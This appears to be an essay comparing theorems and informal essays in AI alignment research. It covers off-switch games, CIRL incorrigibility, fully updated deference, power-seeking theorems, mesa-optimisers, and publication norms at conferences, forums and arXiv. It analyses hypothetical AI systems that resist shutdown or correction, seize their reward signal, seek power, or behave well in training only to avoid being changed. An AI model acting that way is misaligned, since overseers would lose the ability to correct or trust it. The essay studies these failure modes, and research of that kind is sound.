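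Designers wanted robots to be uncertain so that nobody would have to specify human preferences exactly. Neth's more damaging conclusion is that once answers can mislead, the robot's obedience depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), which is presumably just as hard to get right. Anyone could say that people sometimes give misleading answers, but it is much harder to see without a calculation that a 1.2% error rate could be enough. Neth did, however, choose a case in which the robot already had little to gain from asking.

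In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to infer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looked at robots whose programmers have made a mistake. In his game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have got a plus or minus sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always prefers it to the safe one.

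The sign error and the bad outcome occur together in 5% of games. The human loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so no set of instructions gives her a positive average. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth more than obeying.

Carey then tried several repairs. If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives her an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid reaching the point where the command works, the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects to gain by continuing works only if the robot loses some reward by avoiding the switch.

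The 2016 theorem doesn't apply to these robots because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about human preferences are right. Carey objected that an off switch is there for when the designers have made a mistake. He preferred a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, so that safety wouldn't depend on getting all the robot's beliefs right.

Carey didn't need mathematics to argue that a wrongly programmed robot may ignore humans. But working in the same formal framework let him show that nothing the human said would help, and test the obvious repairs one at a time. His counterexamples refute the claim that uncertainty about preferences is enough. They don't show how often such failures would happen, because he chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 himself.

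Another well-known objection, from the MIRI side, appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, which was an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment. The article uses some notation but has no theorem. It points out that a robot that can learn what people want by observing them has a better option than letting them switch it off. It can stay on, learn as much as possible, and then act.

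In the earlier example, if the robot can find out for itself whether the action is worth +10 or −20, it will take the action only when it is good. Doing so is worth 9, as much as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to one who makes mistakes. A robot that expects to learn the action's value later therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

By then the robot is in effect pursuing a fixed goal, the one its way of learning led it to. If that goal matches what people want, they hardly need the off switch. But if the designers gave the robot a flawed way of learning, it will resist correction like any other AI with the wrong goal.

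Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility. In one sentence of ordinary English, they listed as a limitation that the robot's only source of information is the human's use of the switch, and said that with other sources a robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Defining the game probably made this limitation easier to notice, because they had to specify what the robot could observe.

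The objection was informal but still not easy to understand. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre for a general audience, and in it the blogger admits to having struggled with the Arbital article for a very long time.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) contains a lemma about what a robot can learn by watching a person. If everything she might sensibly do for her real goal would also make sense for some other goal, then seeing her act, however rationally, can't make the robot certain which goal she has. For example, if there is only one road out of a village, watching her take it reveals nothing about where she is going. The remaining uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the robot obedient. Arbital had considered a robot that can't resolve its uncertainty and concluded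 that it would simply act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

Neither the lemma nor any other theorem about the game can settle the dispute, because the main disagreement is about whether designers will find a reliable way for robots to learn human values. Someone who expects them to succeed can accept that a robot will eventually stop deferring, while someone who expects them to fail wants an off switch that works anyway.

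*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues (2024), contains the best example of a result that needed mathematics. In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. They found that when each knows something the other doesn't, the robot sometimes should not defer even to a perfectly rational human.

In one example, a robot has code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. When the robot asks for permission, it can't tell the person which type it has.

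| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because she then knows from a request that the code is modern. Her answers are the same in both cases.

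Garber and colleagues prove the surprising result that the robot may ask less often when she knows more. We can see why from the same numbers. If she doesn't know her version, she might as well approve everything, for an average of 0.5, and the robot loses nothing by always asking. Once she knows, she starts refusing requests on version 1.0, including requests to run old code that would have worked, so the robot does better not to ask about old code. Giving the robot less information can also make it ask less, and so can letting the two exchange limited messages.

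This result would have been hard to find or believe without working through a case, though an essayist could explain it afterwards. A designer who hoped to make an AI more obedient by keeping its users better informed might make it less obedient. The model also leaves a lot out. It has a single round and no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original theorem requires there to be no such penalty. In the example that began with a belief of 90%, deferring gains only 2 points even when the human is perfect, so the robot wouldn't ask if the penalty were more than 2 points.

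### Are coherence theorems proof or evidence?

All these robots choose whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average value weighted by probability. The usual defence of that assumption is itself a theorem, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, about agents that choose between gambles with known odds. They assumed that an agent can rank any two gambles, that its rankings never go in a circle, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. They also assumed independence, which means that mixing two gambles in the same way with a third doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Any agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and maximised the probability-weighted average. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents that have to supply the probabilities themselves.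 Philosophers call such results coherence theorems.

Critics of coherence theorems often attack one of the conditions. Kosoy thinks this misses the point, because she regards a coherence theorem as "a piece of evidence, not a completely watertight proof". She finds it impressive that a few plausible conditions lead to something so specific, but she gives more weight to the theories built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She starts from plausible assumptions and sees whether they lead to a theory that is rich, useful and able to explain things.

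This is a sensible answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't answer every objection to a condition. In a famous example from Maurice Allais, many people would choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance shared by both options, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. So this pattern violates independence, and no set of utilities can produce it.

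Some worked-out theories of choice allow these people's preferences by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, though one can still call them irrational. Neth suggests that designers might want a cautious AI to follow such a theory. An agent that does so sometimes turns down free information because it gives more weight to the risk of being misled. It might then have no incentive to find out what people want, and dropping this single condition would remove the off-switch theorem's guarantee that the agent defers to them.

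Another condition is that an agent can rank any two options, which the human may not be able to do. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a person who can't compare some outcomes, perhaps because she has several aims at once. A robot meant to maximise her utility then has no single number to maximise.

Kosoy's kind of evidence is a good reason to use expected utility as the starting point for a theory of ideal agents, but it is much weaker evidence about the systems that companies will build. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected utility. Finding out whether such a system behaves as if it followed one requires testing it.

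In her own research, Kosoy does use theorems as evidence that a framework is worth keeping. Infra-Bayesianism, the part of her programme that deals with worlds too complicated for an agent to model fully, replaces Savage's single probability distribution with sets of distributions. She described her master's thesis, which proves regret bounds in this framework, as "solidifying our confidence" that the approach is viable. Such proofs can show that a framework is consistent and productive, but not that it describes any AI that people will build. That will have to be judged by her other tests, which are whether a theory explains things and whether it is useful in practice.

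## What is lost when theorems are preferred to essays?

Kosoy's tests apply to a theory that somebody has already proposed. Before that, someone has to notice a problem and describe it clearly enough for a mathematician to define. Critics of the preference for theorems say that it discourages this early work, sends newcomers in the wrong direction, and gives some claims more authority than their proofs support.

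### Finding problems before defining them

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compared the field's position in 2021 to that of a doctor asked to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet, with no patients to examine or test drugs on. Experiments on today's AI systems bear on future ones only by analogy, but Shimi didn't dismiss them. He wanted researchers to use every method of reasoning they could get away with, including philosophers' methods, and to explain how each was supposed to produce knowledge.

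Shimi complained that critics often dismissed alignment work because its methods looked strange. They faulted Alignment Forum posts for lacking formalism and some experiments merely for using current technology. Yet his own favourite source of methods was theoretical computer science, which he used to examine informal arguments.

One of those arguments concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is supposed to measure once people try hard to maximise it. If someone puts on running shoes only to go running, the number of times they put them on is a good measure of how much they exercise. But a person who set out to maximise that number would spend the day putting the shoes on and taking them off instead of running. An AI that pursues an approximate statement of what people want could go wrong in a similar way.

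Shimi used a reduction, a standard move in computer science, to answer a possible objection that people's wishes keep changing, so there is no true target for the AI to miss. If a problem is impossible, any harder problem is impossible too, so an AI that can't reliably hit a fixed target can't reliably hit a moving one.

This informal argument is structured like a proof, which makes it easier to criticize. Shimi acknowledged that people dispute whether the moving target is harder to hit. A fixed target is a special case of a moving one, so a method that worked for every moving target would also work for fixed ones. But if people's wishes drift towards whatever the AI gives them, the moving target may be easier to hit, though hitting it that way would not be reassuring.

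*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, is a better-known case of informal work that gave the field a problem to study. Training a neural network is a search through its possible settings for ones that score well. Hubinger and his co-authors asked what would happen if the trained network also searched, for plans that score well by a standard of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Evolution is a precedent. It selected people for how well they passed on their genes, but people use contraception.

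Suppose engineers train a robot in mazes where the exit is always under a green lamp. A robot that looks for exits and a robot that looks for green lamps get the same score in every training maze, so the engineers can't tell from the score which one they have built. They will find out when the robot enters a building where the green lamp isn't at the exit. Hubinger and his co-authors distinguished the problem of choosing the right training objective from the problem of getting a system to pursue it, and called the second one inner alignment. They also described a more worrying possibility, in which a system with the wrong goal understands that it is being trained and behaves well so that nobody will change it.

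The paper, which also appeared as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, contains some notation but no theorems or experiments. A venue that accepted only proofs would have had nothing to assess. In late 2021, Shimi said he was excited by projects including Hubinger's search for properties that engineers could check during training to rule out deception.

The same example, mesa-optimisation, also supports the case for more rigour. In the September 2022 LessWrong exchange about rigour, one commenter suggested that a highly novel idea doesn't need to be rigorous, because its author is drawing attention to it and finding out where people get confused. But the commenter thought that once a large literature exists and its contributors keep talking past one another, as in the work on mesa-optimisation, they are unlikely to get much further without more rigour.

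Hubinger and his co-authors defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a set of options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition is easy to apply to a chess program, but in a large neural network, nobody may be able to identify the options or the objective. Two researchers could agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether it is a mesa-optimiser. They would have to decide what counts as a search before they could prove anything about mesa-optimisers.

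Another participant in the 2022 exchange argued more generally that people in rigorous fields can point to the progress they have made, but nobody can see the progress they missed by neglecting speculative work. The participant asked whether anyone had studied the effects of publication norms, and nobody in the exchange named such a study.

The point is sound, but it leaves the size of the loss unknown, and it also applies when essays are preferred to theorems. Forum readers can't see which disputes a good definition would have ended years ago, or which mathematicians read a few vague posts and never came back. As a compromise, the participant suggested requiring half of a researcher's publications to be rigorous, with no reward for exceeding the quota.

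Informal work can also be much quicker. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a 2021 online conversation, gave an example involving wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. In a 2018 blog post, Demski had described an easy version of the problem and its solution in about a sentence before moving on to harder versions. DeepMind later ran an experiment that, in the commenter's view, mostly confirmed Demski's point. The commenter saw some value in the experiment but thought Demski had made far more progress per hour of work and taken up far less of his readers' time.

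That example compares an essay with an experiment, not a theorem. Researchers may also overestimate how much they could have predicted. When another commenter suggested that the results of most published work are predictable once someone has the main idea, a researcher reviewed his own AI papers and found only two whose experimental results he could have predicted at the start.

Another participant made the fair point that conceptual work had been highly valuable for showing where problems might exist, but was usually confused about how to solve them or what form they would take.

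### Sending newcomers to study mathematics

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky described most alignment research as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He said that people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, and that this rules out real research from the start. He made a few exceptions, saying that Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ideas, Olah was trying to see what goes on inside neural networks, and Stuart Armstrong had done good work on formalising the shutdown problem.

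Shimi responded with an angry comment that blamed Yudkowsky and MIRI for misdirecting people. He wrote that some newcomers were drawn to MIRI's older research because it was the only more formal part of the field, even though it left out most of what matters about alignment. Others thought they couldn't contribute anything relevant until they had learned a lot of mathematics. He had mentored three people like this, all of whom could think well about alignment, and had to convince them that they didn't need advanced mathematics unless they wanted to do something very specific.

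He found this especially sad because he thought the best contribution of Yudkowsky and early MIRI was their less formal, more philosophical work. Open Philanthropy had made a similar judgement in 2016.

Shimi had accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work, but Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that it had spent the previous four years mainly on experiments. He said Yudkowsky's complaint was that researchers trained systems from the outside without looking at what was going on inside them. Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for Olah's work, which is about deep learning and not decision theory, fitted that account. Bensinger also thought Shimi had turned the discussion into a contest over which kind of research deserved more respect, when Yudkowsky's main point was that all the research combined, including MIRI's, was far from enough.

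Since 2018 MIRI had kept most of its new results private, so newcomers could see only what it published, while Bensinger knew what it was doing. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that MIRI's public work was mostly decision theory and logic, including logical induction. Shah didn't particularly agree with Shimi, but he wasn't surprised that someone could honestly believe what Shimi had said. Bensinger accepted that the impression was understandable.

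His corrections were mainly about experiments and don't affect Shimi's account of his three mentees. That account is still weak evidence, because it comes from one mentor, who may have attracted people with this particular worry. We also can't tell from it how many newcomers learned the mathematics and were glad they did. Muehlhauser's 2013 warning about outsiders who treated MIRI's problems as ordinary mathematics gives the account some support.

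Shimi later added a note asking readers to put "I feel like" in front of his judgements, because he had made impressions and frustrations sound like facts. In a longer apology, he said that his attack on MIRI's research came from frustration at seeing people give up experiments that suited them, or decide that they needed advanced mathematics. He accepted that neither was MIRI's official position, though he still thought its influence was partly responsible. He also allowed that newcomers might be right to question themselves in this way, though it had always seemed to him a waste because many of them ended up not working on alignment at all.

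So the norm Shimi described was informal. Newcomers inferred it from MIRI's reputation and from the work they could see, and it could affect them without anyone announcing it.

The thread also shows a drawback of essays, which is that a weak premise is hard to find when the argument is spread over hundreds of them and never stated in one place. Shimi had said that most alignment researchers tried harder than MIRI to justify their work. John Wentworth, another researcher, answered that Yudkowsky had spent several years writing the Sequences largely for that purpose. Shimi had read them and asked which posts criticised the kind of research the two were arguing about. Wentworth replied that none did so specifically, and that the Sequences conveyed the background from which Yudkowsky's view followed, so that an explicit argument would become unnecessary. He also guessed, with low confidence,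 that more than half the people at the organisations Shimi had in mind hadn't read the Sequences.

### Proofs and the claims around them

Although MIRI had built its reputation on mathematics, Yudkowsky was sceptical about what proofs could do for the systems that companies were building. In the 2021 conversation he debated this with Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who considers mathematical proof the most powerful tool for constraining intelligent systems. Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system without proven limits on its behaviour. To keep a robot butler at home, for example, engineers would formally describe the robot, its software and the boundaries of the property, then prove that the robot never crosses those boundaries.

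Yudkowsky asked what theorem anyone could state about a really dangerous system. Engineers can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but those errors aren't what makes the system dangerous. He saw a wide gap between what people can prove about such a system and what they want to be true, such as that it isn't trying to harm anyone. The butler example has the same gap on a smaller scale, because a proof that the butler stays indoors doesn't cover what it persuades a visitor to do outside.

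Omohundro agreed that he wouldn't rely on proofs for the most general AI systems yet. He thought people could get much of what they need from limited systems with precise tasks, such as designing proteins. One commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* objected that mathematicians prove plenty of things about learning algorithms made of long lists of numbers. The commenter thought the bigger problem was that nobody had a satisfactory model of an agent, or of what it means for one to be aligned. Another commenter considered theorems about advanced AI absolutely necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

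Omohundro had also given an early version of the informal argument behind one of the field's best-known theorems. In 2008 he argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In an example from Marvin Minsky, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole planet into computers to do it.

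Critics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

### The power-seeking theorem

Suppose an agent can choose any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and must then stay there forever. It chooses the state with the highest reward. If the ten rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time.

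The agent needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown. It probably prefers one of the other nine states, which is also why it usually avoids any other particular state. But it can move from a running state to a different one later, whereas after shutdown it has no more choices.

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states and actions. In this standard model, an agent moves between states, and its action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. For the main theorem, only the average reward over an unlimited future counts.

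For any assignment of rewards to states, the theorem covers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. It doesn't assume that the rewards are drawn at random. Ten different rewards can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them, again one in ten.

In general, the theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome records how often the agent visits each state. If swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and neither set shares any states with the other outcomes that could be best, then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

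The proof works by pairing reward functions. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state gives a reward function that makes the other state best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the other state. The same reasoning works in much larger environments, such as the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that most ways of rewarding the game's states make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although most of them don't resemble the usual score.

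"Most" here is a count of shuffled goals, not the likelihood that an AI will have one of them. If engineers build an agent whose only aim is to reach the shutdown state, its optimal policy is to shut down. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that the agent would usually prefer something else if somebody shuffled its rewards.

"Power" also has a particular meaning, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the best of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of nine can expect 9/10. Keeping options open therefore counts as seeking power, even when it is harmless. By similar reasoning, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing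 a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it can't be undone.

Even an optimal agent doesn't always seek power in this sense. In Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time.

A simple layout produces these numbers. An agent can enter a side room or go straight into a corridor that leads to two more rooms. It can stay in any of the three rooms, and it can also reach the corridor from the side room. The side room is therefore the more powerful option, because it leaves the agent three rooms to choose from, while the corridor leaves only two. But the agent should enter the side room only if it wants to stay there. If one of the two far rooms is best, which happens two times in three, going through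 the side room only delays the agent.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, but forecasting what real AI systems will do requires several further assumptions.

The 90% in the first example depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It comes from treating shutdown as one state and everything else as nine states. But a robot can shut down in different places and leave different things behind. If the modeller distinguished nine ways of being shut down from nine ways of running, and the agent could reach them all, shutdown would be best half the time.

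The count of shuffled goals is another example. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shuffled goals are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that a good one may be hard to specify. Shimi explained this difficulty by comparing the theorem with work on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving planning problems. The algorithm is usually fast, but in the worst case it takes an impractically long time. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the bad cases are so isolated that a little random noise generally turns them into easy ones. Shimi pictured goals that don't encourage power-seeking as similarly isolated, so a designer who aimed for one would probably miss.

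He also saw that the argument could fail if designers are good at aiming for exactly these goals, or if their mistakes are much smaller than a complete reshuffling. Suppose an engineer means to give shutdown the highest of ten rewards and accidentally swaps two of the ten. Only 9 of the 45 possible swaps involve shutdown, so 80% of swaps leave it on top, compared with 10% of complete reshufflings. Nobody knows which kind of error better models the goals of an advanced AI system.

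The largest assumption is that training produces a near-optimal policy. Turner and colleagues noted that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that most real tasks involve hidden information, which their model leaves out. They still expected the key conclusions to apply, because researchers are trying to make trained systems closer to optimal.

Turner later criticised this use of his result because he had come to think that an optimal policy for a reward function is a poor guide to what a network trained with that reward will do. During training, reward strengthens some of the network's behaviour and weakens the rest, and the network needn't end up seeking reward or searching for the policy that would earn the most. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had given a related warning in 2019, that a trained system might pursue something other than its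 training objective. Such a network could still seek power, but the argument for that would have to rest on how training works, which the theorem doesn't describe.

Philosophers have also questioned the step from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study rational agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires or give them more choices later, but he found no similar tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. Turner and colleagues had only conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and said they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower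 others.

Defenders of formalisation can fairly say that it made all this easier to criticise. Bostrom gives no way to measure his "wide range of final goals", so a sceptic could do little more than call the range too wide. Once Turner and colleagues had replaced it with a count of shuffled rewards, Shimi could ask whether shuffling was the right kind of error to consider, and Gallow could define random desires differently and see which conclusions still held. One LessWrong commenter has suggested a table for the whole field that lists the assumptions behind each approach to alignment and ranks the approaches by how realistic those assumptions are.

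The defence is weaker for the error that bothered Turner, which did not depend on a mistake in the proof. His paper had the word "optimal" in its title and discussed the limitation at the end. The expectation that the results would extend to trained systems was an informal forecast in the discussion section, and a referee could check all the mathematics without learning whether that forecast was any good.

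## Which work gets published, read and cited?

The power-seeking paper shows that a theorem about AI safety can get into a leading machine-learning conference, but authors at NeurIPS can offer experiments instead. The easiest experiments to assess are comparisons on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers, because a busy reviewer can see from one table whether a new method beats the old ones.

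### Benchmarks and borrowed equations

No benchmark can score an argument about a system that nobody has built, so researchers who want to publish at these conferences have a reason to pick problems they can measure on today's models. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify. In practice, they say, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) stand in for the values at issue.

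A better score doesn't necessarily mean that the author's idea worked. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of published improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to new network designs. A later team found that the gains came from more careful tuning of the training settings. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 scored best.

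Jacob Steinhardt was one of the sceptics who questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013. He and Zachary Lipton thought reviewers placed a high value on technical novelty, and that authors responded with needlessly complicated models and "fancy mathematics". Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that one of his papers needed more equations. The colleague was explaining how reviewing worked, not recommending this as good science. Even equations that are hard to decipher tend to persuade reviewers that a paper has technical depth.

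Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. A claim can then mean one thing in the algebra and another in the prose. Nearby mathematics makes weak arguments look stronger, and vague definitions hide problems in the mathematics.

Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's settings during training. Adam performed very well in experiments. The paper also included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, where any low point a search settles in is as low as any other point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with the paper's main use for the method. The proof also turned out to be wrong. Steinhardt acknowledged a similar fault in one of his own papers, where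 a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had limited relevance to the proposed algorithm.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize an equation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, AI safety's most famous book. The equation relates intelligence to "optimization power", and they object that it assumes each can be measured by a single number. They make a similar complaint about fairness researchers, who took terms such as "disparate impact" from legal doctrine and attached them to simple statistics. This could give policymakers the impression that making a system fair is easier than it is.

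Lipton and Steinhardt wrote for a workshop on debates in machine learning. They chose their examples to make a point, didn't count how often the pattern occurred, and offered its causes as speculation. If they are right about reviewers, machine-learning authors can succeed at these conferences with experiments alone but may gain by adding an unnecessary theorem, whereas COLT authors have to prove something worth knowing.

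### Where an essay can go

The same conferences now publish essays too. ICML, another of the largest, opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS opened one in 2025.

A place on one of these tracks became more valuable on 31 October 2025, when arXiv announced a new rule for computer science in *Attention Authors* (2025). Researchers can now submit a review article or position paper only after a journal or conference has accepted it through peer review. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. The library quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those with no new research results, and that computer science had seen a particularly large increase in papers.

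arXiv's rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, The Decoder reported, although arXiv could extend it to other fields with the same problem. 404 Media, a technology news site, at first gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review, but later corrected its story. arXiv has since become stricter about AI-written material in general. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).

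arXiv wasn't trying to promote mathematics, but the rule does put essays at a disadvantage. A computer scientist who proves a small theorem can still submit it as soon as it is written. A colleague with a long conceptual argument has to get it past referees first or put it somewhere else. Stanford Libraries, for instance, encourages the university's authors to use its own repository, which gives a preprint a permanent identifier straight away. The rule may also tempt people to add a token theorem or experiment so that an essay will count as research, which would produce more of what Lipton and Steinhardt complained about.

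### Should researchers leave the forums?

Forum authors can avoid all this by continuing to publish on forums. In a 2022 survey of alignment researchers by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half regarded the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research. Others in the field have repeatedly tried to persuade forum authors to publish elsewhere.

In August 2022, a post on LessWrong argued that many forum posts could easily go on arXiv, sometimes with less than an hour's work. It said people would then find them through Google Scholar, cite them and build on them, and the author would have a clearer claim to the idea. A consultant who used to summarise evidence for governments and companies added that those summaries almost always left out anything missing from the academic indexes.

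Several commenters had more trouble getting their work onto arXiv. One had written up experiments on "grokking", in which a neural network abruptly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. arXiv rejected a crude PDF of the post, then rejected a version that the commenter had paid someone about $200 to typeset. It gave no explanation for the second rejection, even though an arXiv moderator had apparently liked the content. The post was full of experiments, so a lack of rigour is an unlikely reason.

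Another commenter reported the hours spent on a conceptual piece about why people work on agent foundations. The original post probably took its author under 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading. Turning it into a paper took the author another 89 hours and a collaborator 20 to 60. The collaborator thought much of this time went into real improvements, including new text, figures and citations, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins added nothing.

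That collaborator had also helped turn a forum post into a paper classifying the ways Goodhart's law operates. Other authors cited it 7 times in its first year and 50 times after that. Two newer papers with similar origins had no recorded citations yet. He was happy with the exposure the first paper got, but he would presumably have been less willing to spend a hundred hours on it if he had known only about the other two.

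A machine-learning researcher in that thread recommended posting philosophical pieces in arXiv's section on computers and society. That advice is less useful now, because the section is part of the computer science category and the 2025 rule applies to position papers there.

The argument resumed in March 2023, when an academic AI researcher urged LessWrong authors to make their work easier for academics to read and use. He also suggested, cynically, that leaving research unpublished protects its author from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to ask the author, and nobody more experienced shows that the work is wrong or out of date. Readers pointed out that forum posts are free, unlike many journal articles. One of them suggested a simpler explanation, that formatting papers and dealing with referees is boring, and people exaggerate how burdensome boring tasks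 are.

The fullest reply came from a researcher who had moved into alignment and worked on ideas from neuroscience. He thought that, for some people, getting results into machine-learning conferences would halve the time left for research and for talking to fellow specialists. The loss would be greater, he thought, if hoping to publish changed which problems they chose. He compared the field to climate modelling. He wants climate modellers to spend most of their time improving their models, using whatever jargon suits them, while other people explain the results to the public. Similarly, he expected academics who worry about AI risk to pass on the good ideas from alignment. He had never written a peer-reviewed paper on alignment, but he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had put the same effort into journal papers.

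His opponent answered that publication is a public good. The author does the work but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought forum writers could easily convince themselves they were making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work was half-finished or already known. He said he had to think more clearly when he wrote for referees. But he accepted that the neuroscience writer was unusually good at reaching academics by other means, and he worried mainly about people who never try.

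Both of them could be right, because they had different people in mind. A newcomer with no record and no contacts outside the forums has a lot to gain from referees, while someone who already talks to the relevant experts has less. The neuroscience writer's warning about the choice of problem is relevant to theorems and essays because publishing outside the forums means writing something that a particular venue will accept. Reviewers at learning-theory conferences want proofs, while most machine-learning reviewers want experiments.

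Neither side said much about theorems. A commenter who preferred the forums said that mathematical rigour was a separate issue, and suggested using tags to distinguish long, rigorous posts from quick notes.

### The theorem that got 22 upvotes

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Oxford, made the opposite complaint in an online defence of peer review. More than two years earlier, he and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, had published a theorem at COLT. He described it as showing, roughly, that if a certain parameter of a certain agent is high enough, the agent will not aim to kill everyone and will still reach at least human-level intelligence. He was sure most AI safety researchers would have predicted that no such theorem would ever appear. Yet by then the Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment, and as far as he knew it wasn't on any AI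 safety syllabus.

He didn't name the paper, but the two corollaries he cited by number match those in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The paper describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those hypotheses.

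Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses and two plans. Under the first hypothesis, which it considers 90% likely, a bold plan earns 0.9 and a cautious plan 0.6. Under the second, the bold plan earns nothing and the cautious plan 0.5. An ordinary agent compares the averages, 0.81 and 0.59, and picks the bold plan. A pessimistic agent with β set to 0.8 also picks the bold plan, because the first hypothesis's probability exceeds β and the agent can ignore the second. If β is 0.95, it has to consider both. The bold plan's worst result is then 0 and the cautious plan's is 0.5, so it picks the cautious plan.

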